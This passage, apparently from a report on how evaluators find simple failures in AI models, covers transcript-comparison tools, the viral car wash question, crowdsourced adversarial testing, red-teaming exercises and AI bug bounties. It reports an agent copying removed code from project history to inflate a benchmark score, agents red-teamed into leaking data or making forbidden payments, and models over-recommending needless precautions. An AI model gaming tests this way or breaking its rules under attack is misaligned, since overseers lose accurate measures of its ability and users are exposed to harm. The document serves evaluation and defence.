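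These methods suit an evaluator who already has a specific failure in mind. They would not have found the reversal curse in 2020, because nobody knew to describe it. A broader description, such as "gives an answer that any adult would know is wrong", would cover the reversal curse and most other simple failures. But the judge would then have to recognise wrong answers without being told what to look for, which is the oracle problem from the previous section.

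### Comparing groups without naming anything

An evaluator can avoid describing the failure by comparing two groups of outputs and asking what is different. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, do this for agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps by running commands and editing files. Hodoscope works on the transcripts:

1. It splits each transcript into single actions, such as running one command.
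2. A language model summarises each action without the details of the task, so that searching for a function looks the same in any project.
3. The program places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together.
4. For each point on the map, it takes the density of one group's actions and subtracts the average density of the other groups'.
5. A person reads a few actions from the areas where one group stands out and decides whether anything is wrong.

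The researchers used it to compare models on Commit0, a benchmark in which an agent has to rewrite code that was removed from a project. MiniMax-M2.5 stood out for how often it looked through the project's history. The benchmark's makers had left the original code there, and the model was copying it. Without the history, its score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

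This was a flaw in the test rather than a simple failure of a model, but it had gone unnoticed in much the same way. A reviewer following Hodoscope's suggested order would have found an example of the copying in the first action. In two other sets of transcripts with known problems, finding an example took three or four actions on average.

| Transcripts | Actions read with Hodoscope | Actions read at random |
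|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduced the reading by a factor of 6 to 23. But on Commit0, reading about six of MiniMax's actions at random would probably have revealed the copying too. The tool helps most when the problem is rare, and reading some transcripts may be enough to find common problems.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, compare a model before and after a change, such as more training or an edit to its stored facts. Both versions answer the same prompts, which the researchers group by topic. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes one difference, such as "the new version gives more warnings".

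With only 20 pairs, a model can easily see a pattern that isn't there. A second model therefore reads new answers without knowing which version wrote them, and scores how well each one fits the description. The researchers keep a proposed difference only if the scores separate the two versions more than chance would explain. They also correct for the number of proposed differences they test, because if all 135 were false, some would still pass an ordinary test by luck.

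To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed one version to adopt a persona and tried to recover it from prompts about other subjects. In all four trials for each of 36 personas, at least one of the confirmed differences described the persona. On average, 65% of the prompt groups revealed it. This is an easy test, though, because a persona affects nearly every answer. If a change causes a mistake in one answer out of 500, 20 pairs have only a 4% chance of including an example.

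The results on real changes depended heavily on the prompts:

| Change to the model | Differences confirmed with prompts about personality | With prompts designed to reveal stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's written reasoning | 108 of 135 (80%) | 25 of 50 (51%) |
| Editing stored facts | 41 of 135 (30%) | 37 of 50 (75%) |

The counts are averages over several runs. An evaluator who used only the personality prompts would have greatly underestimated how much editing facts affected the model. Several different sets of prompts are therefore better than one large set of similar prompts.

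This kind of comparison might have caught the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update if people had described their plans or doubts in some of the prompts. It would not have found the reversal curse, because both models would have had it.

### Does a searching model share the target's gaps?

A language model that searches for another model's failures may miss the same things the other does if both learned from similar text. Whether this matters depends on what the searching model is used for.

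A model can write a question that it cannot answer. In the main experiment by Jain and colleagues, the questioner and the target began as copies of the same small model, and the questioner's questions often exposed mistakes even before any training. The questioner could write a question about how many people were in a photograph without having to count them.

But a model that writes test questions can leave out whole subjects. Claude Sonnet 3.5 filled some of the gaps in the ability grid that GPT-4o wrote for itself, so using two models from different companies is likely to leave fewer gaps than using one.

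Shared gaps matter more when a model has to judge the answers. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which an agent on SWE-bench looked up the correct answer in a project's history. The model called it "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after the researchers gave it a report describing the trick. So a judge can miss a failure that it would recognise if someone pointed it out.

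The Go experiments show that different training can remove a gap. Just before the end of games it lost to the passing trick, KataGo predicted that it would win by about 135 points on average, when it was one move from losing by 86. The adversary's network, which had trained on games full of such positions, predicted its own chance of winning almost exactly. Neural networks can therefore judge these positions well, and KataGo had not trained on enough of them. An evaluator who has to use a model as a judge can likewise give it examples of the failure, but only after somebody has found the failure.

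Searches can go wrong in several ways, and some are easier to detect than others.

| What goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The question writer leaves out a subject | The results look normal. The gap appears only next to questions from another model or from people |
| The judge accepts wrong answers | A person rereads a sample of accepted answers and finds mistakes |
| The judge or answer key rejects right answers | Failures pile up in one subject, and people who check them side with the target |
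| The search keeps finding the same failure | Most cases fall into one group, and few new groups appear |
| The questions become too hard | People need more than a minute, or get them wrong too |
| Both sides of a comparison have the failure | The comparison finds no difference, but a person reading either side finds mistakes |

Researchers can also estimate how often a search misses something by running it on models with deliberately planted flaws. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models built for this purpose.

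When a search keeps returning the same failure, the evaluator can block that failure in the target and search again, as Wang and colleagues did with the passing trick. An evaluator who can't change the target can instead tell the search to give no credit for that failure. Starting again from different questions also helps, because a search tends to stay near the first weakness it finds. Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack by starting from an early version of the adversary that had not yet learned to build rings.

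## Recruiting outsiders to look

A model that writes tests can leave out the same subjects as the model it is testing, and so can a team of evaluators who all read the same papers. Outsiders have different habits, so a bookkeeper, a teenager and a delivery driver will each type things that an evaluator would not. Few outsiders have assumptions about which questions are too easy to be worth asking.

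Outsiders also far outnumber evaluators. Suppose a model makes a certain mistake on one ordinary prompt in 10,000. An evaluator who tries 1,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of seeing it, while 10,000 people who try 20 prompts each will see it about 20 times in total. But the evaluator learns of those sightings only if someone notices the mistake and reports it. If one sighting in a hundred leads to a report, the chance of the evaluator hearing about the mistake is 18%. Low reporting is common, as Miller and colleagues found among Unix users.

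The reports that do arrive take work to use. Many describe the same failure, some omit the prompt or the name of the product, and the most widely shared are about funny mistakes.

### The car wash question

In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chat assistants that they wanted to wash their car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, and the question spread across social media.

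Within days Opper, a company whose software connects customers to many different models, ran the test systematically (Wunderlich, 2026, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). The company asked 53 models the question with no other instructions and required each to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 42 chose "walk". Opper then asked each model ten more times.

| Right answers in ten runs | Models |
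|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

Six of the 11 models that answered correctly on the single try answered incorrectly in later runs. Perplexity's Sonar first recommended driving, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the next ten runs it gave the same argument but concluded each time that the user should walk. An evaluator who recorded only the first recommendation would have marked Sonar correct.

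Opper also had Rapidata, a company that collects quick judgements from large numbers of people, ask 10,000 people the question with the same two options. Of these, 71.5% said to drive. Only seven of the 53 models did better.

### Is it a trick question?

Some people blamed the question, including one quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* who called it a "stupid and unclear example". The criticism has some merit. A person who asks whether to walk or drive can usually do either, so the question implies that both would work. It also doesn't mention where the car is.

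The objection has some support, because 28.5% of the human participants chose walking. Carelessness could explain all of those answers only if 57% of participants had pressed a button at random, so the wording probably misled some of them. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of four people solved it. A question that 71.5% of people get right has about a two in three chance of passing that test, so this one is a borderline simple failure.

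However, the models' reasons do not suggest that they read the question differently. Most recommended walking because it saves fuel over a short distance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that an automatic car wash might require the car, but still chose walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking there and then driving the car through, although the car would still be at home.

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) answers the objection better because it tests many questions with the same structure. The team, mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote 100 everyday scenarios in which an unstated fact rules out the tempting option. Five people judged each scenario, and the team kept only those where at least four agreed on the answer. Ten models then answered every scenario seven times. They got 73% right on scenarios like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination, and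 92–100% on the other kinds. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models said to drive only 46% of the time on average. The objection has some force against the original wording, but models still make the mistake on questions that people find clear.

Li and colleagues also tested seven openly available models with the car wash at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked about a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. At 100 metres, six of the seven models preferred walking in all six wordings of the car wash question. As the distance grew, their preference for walking fell along nearly the same curve as for coffee, only somewhat lower, and they switched to driving at between 200 metres and three kilometres. The need for the car thus only reduced their preference for walking, when it should have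 ruled walking out. The seventh model favoured driving, but its curve had the same shape. It was right because it had little preference for walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away.

### The half of the failure that nobody joked about

A model can answer the car wash question correctly just by favouring driving. Li and colleagues therefore wrote a second version of each scenario, with a small edit that removes the hidden fact and reverses the right answer. For example, a person moving a couch needs a vehicle, but if the couch is changed to a lamp, they can carry it.

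Let *p*₁ be how often a model picks the option that the hidden fact requires when the fact is present, and *p*₂ how often it picks the same option when the fact is gone. Its selectivity is

*S* = *p*₁ − *p*₂

A model that always says "drive" has a *p*₁ of 1, which looks perfect, but a selectivity of 0.

| | Fact present (*p*₁) | Fact removed (*p*₂) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
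| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

(The figures for people are somewhat flattering, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the scenarios.)

All ten models took unnecessary precautions more often than they missed necessary ones. Claude Opus 4.6, which had been right on all ten of Opper's runs, never missed a necessary precaution but took one in 18% of the cases where none was needed. The public had found only the missed precautions, probably because few people would post a screenshot of a chatbot recommending a van to move a lamp.

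A one-sided test can also make a fix look better than it is. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered the bare question correctly in 20 tries. When instructed to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result, it was right 85% of the time. But an instruction that makes a model favour driving in every scenario would produce the same improvement. Li and colleagues tried three similar instructions on four models and scored both versions of each scenario. Only one of the 12 combinations of instruction and model reliably improved selectivity, and by just 0.04.

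### How later models do

Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, told the company's magazine that the example no longer worked because models had learned it from Reddit. That was at best partly true. In May 2026 the blogger chorrocks put a similar question to current models in 51 single runs, mostly through consumer apps, for *The Carwash Test, Part II*. Eleven runs gave a clean right answer, 21 failed, and the other 19 fell in between.

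Four GPT models, from 5.2 to 5.5, gave the same wrong answer word for word with reasoning off, but all except GPT-5.4 passed with reasoning on. DeepSeek R1 failed in April and passed in May, while a new default model from Mistral failed in modes where its predecessor had succeeded. These were single runs, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue et al., 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that cannot work as described, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon. Each request included numbers meant to draw the model into calculating. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, noticed the problem and declined to go along with it 54.8% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 45.5% of the time. The researchers selected requests that a strong model had already failed, so these figures exaggerate how often the failure occurs. Models could often supply the missing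 fact when asked about it without the surrounding task, so most of the failures come from not using the fact rather than from lacking it.

These tests cover models up to the middle of 2026 and are weak evidence about the ones released since.

### Paying people to beat a classifier

The public found the car wash failure by accident, but evaluators can also recruit outsiders to search for failures. An early example is *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011). Its target was a program that scored web pages for hate speech so that advertisers could avoid pages that contained it.

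The errors that mattered most were hateful pages that the program confidently rated as harmless. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If the program catches 95% of hateful pages, a checker has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one that the program missed.

The researchers instead paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to submit pages that would fool the program. Workers earned one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each page that fooled it. Trusted reviewers decided the true answer for each page. The design needed several changes.

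| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether a page had worked | The program showed its verdict at once |
| Workers mostly sent harmless pages that the program had flagged, which were easier to find | The researchers made each type of error a separate task |
| Some workers sent random pages and insisted that the program was wrong | With separate tasks, the system could reject many of these immediately |
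| Serious and minor errors earned the same | The payment rose with the program's confidence in its wrong answer |

In the final version, 27% of the pages that workers submitted for hate speech exposed an error, compared with 9% of a sample that reviewers checked in the usual way. For a second program, which detected adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. These percentages overstate how good the crowd was at finding errors, because workers saw the program's classification before submitting and could discard pages it had classified correctly. Attenberg and colleagues do not report how many people took part or how many pages they looked at, so it is unclear how much work it took to find each error.

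The stronger evidence is that the crowd found different kinds of error from the usual sample. In a quarter of the errors the crowd found, the program had been completely confident that an offensive page was harmless, whereas the usual sample mostly contained pages that the program had only narrowly misclassified. A new classifier trained on the errors the crowd found could recognise others from the same collection, but not those from the usual sample. Each method therefore found patterns that the other missed, which is a good reason to use both.

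Evaluators of language models can borrow the idea of rewarding people for finding confident errors. They could give the most credit for a question that the model gets wrong on all ten runs but nine out of ten people get right.

### Repairing the model and asking again

Yixin Nie and colleagues turned this kind of game into a series of rounds in *Adversarial NLI* (2020). A worker received a short passage and wrote a statement that the passage made true, made false or left open. The model answered immediately. If the model was wrong, other workers checked whether the writer was right.

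In the first round, about 18% of the statements fooled the model and passed the check. The researchers then trained a stronger model, partly on the statements they had collected, and the share fell to about 8% in the second round. In the third round, which used another updated model and passages from more varied sources, it was about 9%. The crowd therefore kept finding errors after each update, though about half as often as in the first round. The rounds produced more than 160,000 training examples, including statements that the model had judged correctly. Many of the statements that fooled the model required outside knowledge or several steps of reasoning, so not all of its errors were simple failures.

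Facebook then opened the method to the public through a website called Dynabench, which began with four tasks: the one from *Adversarial NLI*, answering questions about a passage, judging sentiment and detecting hate speech. By 2021 it held more than a quarter of a million examples, most of them from *Adversarial NLI*. The organisers chose the tasks, so people could find new ways for a model to fail at those tasks but could not discover others that needed testing.

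### Three large red-teaming exercises

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or misbehave. In 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had crowd workers try to draw harmful answers from language models in open-ended conversations. In August 2023 visitors to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, spent short sessions testing eight models on 21 set challenges, such as getting a model to produce false arithmetic or invented geography. In the spring of 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a month-long competition in which participants tried to make 22 AI agents break their rules in 44 scenarios, for example by revealing private data or making a forbidden payment.

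| Exercise | People | Attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 324 | 38,961 | Rated on a scale, so no single count |
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | 17,469 conversations | 2,702 (15%) |
| Gray Swan, 2025 | Nearly 2,000 | 1.8 million | More than 60,000 (3%) |

The three totals count repeats as well as new failure modes, so they are much larger than the number of distinct flaws. Gray Swan's 22 agents and 44 scenarios make at most 968 combinations, which means an average of more than 60 successful attacks per combination. Many attacks that worked on one agent also worked on others.

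Few of the failures that participants found were simple in the sense used here, because participants were trying to mislead the model. At DEF CON, a student got a model to agree that 9 + 10 = 21 after some back-and-forth. The model would presumably have answered 19 if asked directly, so its weakness was giving in to the user. An evaluator who wants simple failures should tell participants to ask plain questions.

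### Whom to invite and what to tell them

The number of participants can be misleading too. About 50 of Anthropic's workers produced roughly 80% of the attempts, averaging more than 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. An evaluator who wants variety should limit how many attempts each person can contribute and spend the money on recruiting more people.

Recruits should differ from the evaluators, and from one another, in work, age and language. For the invoice model from earlier, the people who now process the invoices are an obvious choice. A few people who have never seen an invoice are also useful, because they may ask what the date at the top means.

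Open instructions, such as "use this for a week and note anything that surprises you", let people find failures in abilities that nobody had listed. Set challenges like those at DEF CON make results easier to compare but limit what people look for. Vandenhof and Law propose a method between the two in *Contradict the Machine*. They approximate a model's confident predictions with simple rules, show these to workers and challenge them to find exceptions. If the rule were "for any distance under a kilometre, it recommends walking", many people would soon think of an errand that requires the car.

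Examples of past failures show people what a useful report looks like, but they also suggest what to look for. One solution is to hold the first session without examples and show them before the second.

If people earn credit for every failure, the easiest strategy is to find one and resubmit it with a word changed. Giving most of the credit to the first report of each failure mode discourages this. A few later reports should still earn some credit, because they show that the failure doesn't depend on one person's wording.

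### Sorting the reports

A report of a failure is hard to use unless the evaluator can reproduce the failure, and a model can fail under some conditions but not others. *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem*, a post from the United Nations University, describes a user asking GPT-5 to solve 10.9 = *x* + 10.11 in Microsoft's office software. GPT-5 answered −0.21 in one mode, but in another it wrote a short program and gave the right answer, 0.79. A report that said only "GPT-5 can't subtract" would have omitted the mode, which an evaluator would need to reproduce the error.

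The instructions around a question matter as much. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly in all 100 runs when its only instructions were the four-part framework Jo had used. When the same framework was placed inside two longer sets of instructions, like those companies put in their products, the model was right in 0 of 20 runs with one set and 6 of 20 with the other. Users normally can't see a product's instructions, so the evaluator has to repeat the test in the product as well as on the bare model.

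A workable procedure for each report is:

1. Ask for the exact prompt, the full answer, the product, the mode and the date.
2. Run the prompt ten times under the same conditions, and ten times on the model without the product's instructions.
3. Have five people who have not seen the report answer the question. If two or more get it wrong, file it separately as a possible trick question.
4. Write three variants, and one version in which the right answer is reversed, as Li and colleagues did.
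5. Group the report with others that seem to share its cause, and count how many different people reported each group.

Comparing the wording of the answers is also useful. The four GPT models that gave identical text about the car wash probably shared one source for their replies, so an evaluator should count those replies as one failure.

Reviewing 1,000 reports at ten minutes each would take 167 hours. A program can merge reports with nearly identical prompts before anybody reads them. A person should still check a sample of the merged reports, because "walk or drive to the car wash" and "walk or drive to buy a gift card at the car wash" have opposite answers.

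### Complaints from people who were not asked

Ordinary users outnumber any group an evaluator could recruit, but few will fill in a form to report a failure. More often they tell the model it is wrong, rephrase the question or give up. With users' permission, an evaluator can search conversations for a short question followed by a correction such as "count again". Evaluators can also search support messages and social media. Humanity's First Exam began with widely shared posts about such failures. Somebody also has to be responsible for passing complaints on to the people who test the model, which was the missing step with Husk's "seventeen".

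Complaints are more useful for finding failures than for measuring how common they are. Users can object to good answers and, as OpenAI's experience with flattery shows, approve of bad ones. They also report only the mistakes they notice. Someone who asks a model how many invoices on a page are unpaid could count them in a minute, but is asking to avoid counting, and so may not notice a wrong answer. To find the mistakes users miss, an evaluator has to check a random sample of answers that nobody complained about.

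### When everyone reports the same failure

Crowds and researchers can both settle on one popular kind of failure. Between February and July 2026, at least seven published tests used the car wash question or close variants of it.

The number of groups among the reports is a poor warning sign, because it can stay the same while one group takes over. A better measure is the effective number of groups,

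1/(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *pₖ*²)

where each *p* is now one group's share of the reports. If 200 reports fall evenly into ten groups, the effective number is 10. If 155 of them are about errands that need a car and the other nine groups have five reports each, there are still ten groups, but the effective number is 1.6.

If a group of similar reports grows suddenly after a post goes viral, and the new prompts copy the post's phrasing, people are probably repeating the example instead of searching for failures themselves. The evaluator can check what share of reports the group made up before the post.

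A low effective number might also mean that the model has one dominant failure. To check, an evaluator can recruit new people and randomly split them in half, giving one half the usual instructions and telling the other that the popular failure earns no credit. If the second half finds many failures that the first half does not, the original recruits had settled for the popular failure. If it finds very few, the popular failure may well be most of what people like these can find.

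The example can also become less useful as a test if it gets popular, since developers may train their models on it. Willison (2026), who has long asked new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, describes how Dylan Castillo checked for this. Castillo combined eight animals with six vehicles and gave each of the 48 prompts to seven models three times. If a model draws a pelican on a bicycle much better than it draws the other combinations, it was probably trained on that prompt. An evaluator could do the same for the car wash question with eight errands and six destinations, including some errands for which walking is the right answer.

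## Paying for reports of flaws

Few users report the failures they see, partly because reporting takes time and earns them nothing. A bug bounty pays outsiders for reports of flaws that meet published rules. Software companies mostly use bounties to find security flaws. Google paid over $17 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also pay for some reports about their AI products. The rules of these bounties cover ordinary wrong answers in only one narrow case, so the bounties cannot reveal simple failures outside it.

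### From a report to a payment

Most programmes follow similar steps. The rules Anthropic published in May 2026 for reporting flaws in its infrastructure and code are typical.

1. The company publishes the scope: which products people may test, which flaws it pays for and what conduct it forbids.
2. A researcher who finds a flaw sends in a report with the steps to reproduce it. Anthropic pays nothing for a report that is too vague to reproduce.
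3. Staff follow the steps and see whether the flaw appears.
4. They check for duplicates. Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays once for several flaws with the same underlying cause.
5. They rate the severity, which largely determines the payment. GitHub's *Rewards Structure* offers $20,000 to $30,000 or more for a critical flaw, such as one that lets an intruder bypass the login.
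6. The company pays the researcher and repairs the flaw. Anthropic asks researchers to agree on the timing with it before they publish.

Severity often depends on what the flaw exposes. The *Bug Bounty Maturity Framework*, a guide from HackerOne, which hosts bounties for other firms, gives the example of a flaw that lets an outsider extract data. The flaw is rated high instead of critical because the data contain only users' preferences and settings.

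Flaws in a language model are harder to reproduce and to check for duplicates than flaws in software. A software flaw usually reappears when someone repeats the steps, but a model may give a wrong answer on only three runs out of ten. A programmer can also read the code to see whether two flaws have the same cause, while nobody can yet reliably tell whether two wrong answers from a model do.

### Why programmes need newcomers

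Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied when 35 public bug bounty programmes on HackerOne paid rewards. Most programmes had a burst of discoveries within weeks of launch. The rate then fell roughly as 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. On this curve, a programme's tenth week brings about 40% as many discoveries as its first, and its 52nd about a fifth as many.

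To explain why people leave, the researchers modelled what one person can expect to gain from continuing. Let *k* be the number of flaws the person has found, *Pₖ* the chance of getting that far, and *Rₖ* the total reward by then. The model assumes that each further flaw is a constant fraction β as likely as the one before:

*Pₖ*₊₁ = β*Pₖ*, with β less than 1

*Uₖ* = *Pₖ* × *Rₖ*

*Uₖ* is the expected payoff. If the chance of another flaw falls faster than the rewards grow, the payoff shrinks and the person does better to search elsewhere. The researchers then estimated both from the data:

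| | Within one programme | Across all programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching *k* flaws | Falls as *k*^−1.85 | Falls as *k*^−1.05 |
| Total reward | Grows as *k*^1.40 | Grows as *k*^1.24 |
| Expected payoff | Falls as *k*^−0.45 | Grows as *k*^0.19 |
| Change in payoff when *k* doubles | −27% | +14% |

So researchers can earn more by moving to a new programme, and they do. Each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one. Researchers also found slightly more flaws per person in programmes with more participants, since the total grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.10. Maillart and colleagues conclude that each person has a particular set of skills and soon runs out of flaws those skills can find. They advise companies to spend money on recruiting newcomers rather than on keeping people who have already done well.

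The data support this advice less firmly than the model does. On the fitted curve, 28% of people with one flaw find a second, while 84% of those with ten find an eleventh. If β were constant, the two percentages would be the same. People evidently differ a great deal in skill or persistence, so part of the fall comes from casual participants leaving early. Programmes with many flaws may also attract more researchers, in which case recruiting more people would help less than the 1.10 implies.

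Still, it makes sense for an evaluator of language models to recruit newcomers, because people who have run out of ideas tend to repeat their old tests. Maillart and colleagues also suggest promoting major software updates to create a new burst of interest, and the release of a new model is an obvious time to do this.

### Twitter's bounty for bias

In September 2020 a doctoral student, Colin Madland, posted that Twitter's image-cropping program favoured his face over a Black colleague's. The program chose which part of a picture to show in a preview. Users spent that weekend testing it on people of different races, genders and ages, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021). Twitter's own analysis later confirmed a bias, and the company published the code in May 2021.

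That summer Twitter offered prizes for finding other harms the program could cause. Twitter's rules (2021) let anyone with a HackerOne account enter between July 30 and August 6. Entrants received the code and designed their own assessment, preferably with both measurements and a description of who might be harmed. Four judges reviewed the entries. Twitter kept the contest separate from its security bounty, where it would have closed reports of bias as "Not Applicable".

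The company paid out $7,000 in all, according to Tech Brew (2021), and announced these winners:

| Award | What the entry showed |
|---|---|
| First | The program favoured slimmer people and lighter skin |
| Second | It tended to crop out elderly and disabled people |
| Third | It favoured Latin script over Arabic script in bilingual memes |
| Most innovative | It favoured emojis with lighter skin tones |

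Twitter paid the first prize of $3,500 to a user who showed that its AI favors slimmer people, DesignTAXI reported. Twitter also linked to the code for each winning entry, according to 9to5Mac, so other people could reuse the tests.

There is no single right way to crop an image, so these biases only loosely fit the definition of a simple failure. But anyone can see that a preview has cut out the person in a wheelchair, and the contest shows that a bounty can find such flaws when the organizers ask for them. Users had found the first bias without being paid, and entrants found several others within a week. Entrants also had to demonstrate a pattern, which is more useful than a single odd crop.

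The winners' findings had little direct effect on users because Twitter had already dropped the image-cropping program, as The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021) notes. The contest also ran only once, with no standing offer for people who noticed flaws later.

### What AI developers pay for

AI companies' programmes mostly cover attacks. The table below summarises the rules OpenAI (2026) published in March for its Safety Bug Bounty, Anthropic's public rules, and the rules of Google's October 2025 AI programme as described in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.

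| Company | Pays for | Excludes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Attacks that make an agent leak data or do harm, leaks of company secrets, ways around account restrictions | Jailbreaks, and breaches of content rules that cause no demonstrable harm |
| Anthropic | Security flaws in its infrastructure and code | Anything about the content of a model's answers, including jailbreaks and hallucinations |
| Google | Attacks that change a user's account or data, leak private information or steal a model | Jailbreaks and other problems with content |

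The companies have also run programmes to find flaws that could allow serious misuse. OpenAI offers up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that gets the model to answer all of the company's test questions about biological risks. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced another programme, which led to a further one that tested the safeguards on Claude Opus 4. All of these programmes required an invitation or an application.

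Google had paid over $430,000 for AI-related reports by October 2025, according to *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). An invitation-only event in Tokyo that April produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. If the $430,000 includes those rewards, the event accounts for nearly all of it.

None of this money was for ordinary wrong answers. Anthropic's rules exclude hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that Google's do too. OpenAI may pay for other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific, practical remedy. Miscounting coffee mugs would not qualify, but confusing the larger and smaller of two doses on a medicine label might. Even then, the remedy could be more training, which is hard to call a specific fix.

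These bounties therefore reveal very little about simple failures. If a model has had a bounty for two years and nobody has been paid for reporting a simple failure, that is no evidence that the model has none.

Google directs complaints about content to the feedback tool inside each product. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that this tool records the model version and the user's context, which staff need to diagnose the problem. This makes sense because failures often depend on the mode or the product. But the tool offers no reward to people who spend an evening looking for failures.

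Cost is probably another reason. Suppose a model answers 100 million prompts a day and makes a simple mistake on one in 10,000. That makes 10,000 failure cases a day, and paying $100 for each would cost $1 million a day. A company could afford to pay once for each failure mode, but it would first have to decide which cases belong to the same one.

### Paying for gaps in the documentation

One bounty came closer to covering ordinary mistakes. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-ended exercise in August 2024 in which 495 hackers tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Participants won cash if they showed that the public needed clearer information about the model's purpose, abilities or hazards. A panel from the model's safety programme decided which reports called for a change to the model's documentation.

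Under a rule like this, someone could be paid for reporting a simple failure if the documentation implied that the model would succeed. For example, if a developer advertised that its model reads charts, someone could report that the model cannot identify the taller of two bars. The rule resembles the requirement that a simple failure be surprising. It also lets the developer act at once, since correcting a document is much quicker than retraining a model.

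However, a developer can avoid paying by promising very little. If the documentation warns that the model "may make mistakes", a strict panel could reject almost any report. The warning has to be specific enough for a user to know which tasks to check.

### Sharing reports and protecting researchers

A failure found in one model often exists in others, but a bounty normally alerts only one company. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a proposal by 34 authors to address this. The proposal has four main parts: a standard form for reporting flaws, a centre that passes reports to every company affected, legal protection for researchers, and bounties that cover more than security.

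On the form, the reporter gives the system, the time, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it violates. For flaws in a model's output, the proposal also recommends stating how often the bad output appears on relevant prompts. A rate such as "fails on seven runs out of ten" would make reports much easier to compare.

Evaluators need legal protection because companies' terms of service may forbid "automatic data collection", so an evaluator who sends a chatbot 100,000 generated questions could be breaking them. The proposal asks companies to promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules, a promise known as a safe harbour. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators in February 2025.

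HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. CyberScoop reports that it is meant to cover research on unintended behaviour and outputs that can affect security. The safe harbour in Anthropic's bounty rules covers people looking for security vulnerabilities under those rules, so an evaluator running a large search for arithmetic mistakes could not safely rely on it.

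Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts for *FLARE-AI*. Only three of the systems let people report anonymously. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Developers need to know the model's version, the mode and whether the person used a website or another company's product, but most systems recorded only the model's name or left other details to a free-text box. The researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

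They then built FLARE-AI, a free reporting system with six required fields and up to 30 in all. It accepts every kind of flaw and can address one report to many organisations. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) point out in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in separate forms for a dozen organisations can take a day or more. A single report would have suited the car wash failure, which many companies' models shared.

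| Proposal of March 2025 | Progress by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Standard report | FLARE-AI released a working demo in July |
| Centre that passes reports on | The demo delivers reports to a few organisations that have agreed to receive them |
| Legal protection | HackerOne published a standard promise that companies can adopt |
| Bounties beyond security | OpenAI pays for some safety risks, but not for ordinary wrong answers |

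There are no figures yet on whether FLARE-AI has led to more reports or faster repairs.

### A rule that would pay for simple failures

A company that wanted reports of simple failures could pay according to how many people a failure affects and how much it costs them, with a bonus for a new failure mode. One possible rule is

payment = 0.1 × *n* × *f* × *h* + *b*

Here *n* is the number of prompts a month that could trigger the failure, *f* is the share of runs that go wrong, and *h* is the average cost to the user of one wrong answer. Only the first report of a new failure mode earns a bonus *b* of $2,000. Before paying, the company would check that untrained people can solve the task in about a minute.

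With invented figures, four reports might earn the following:

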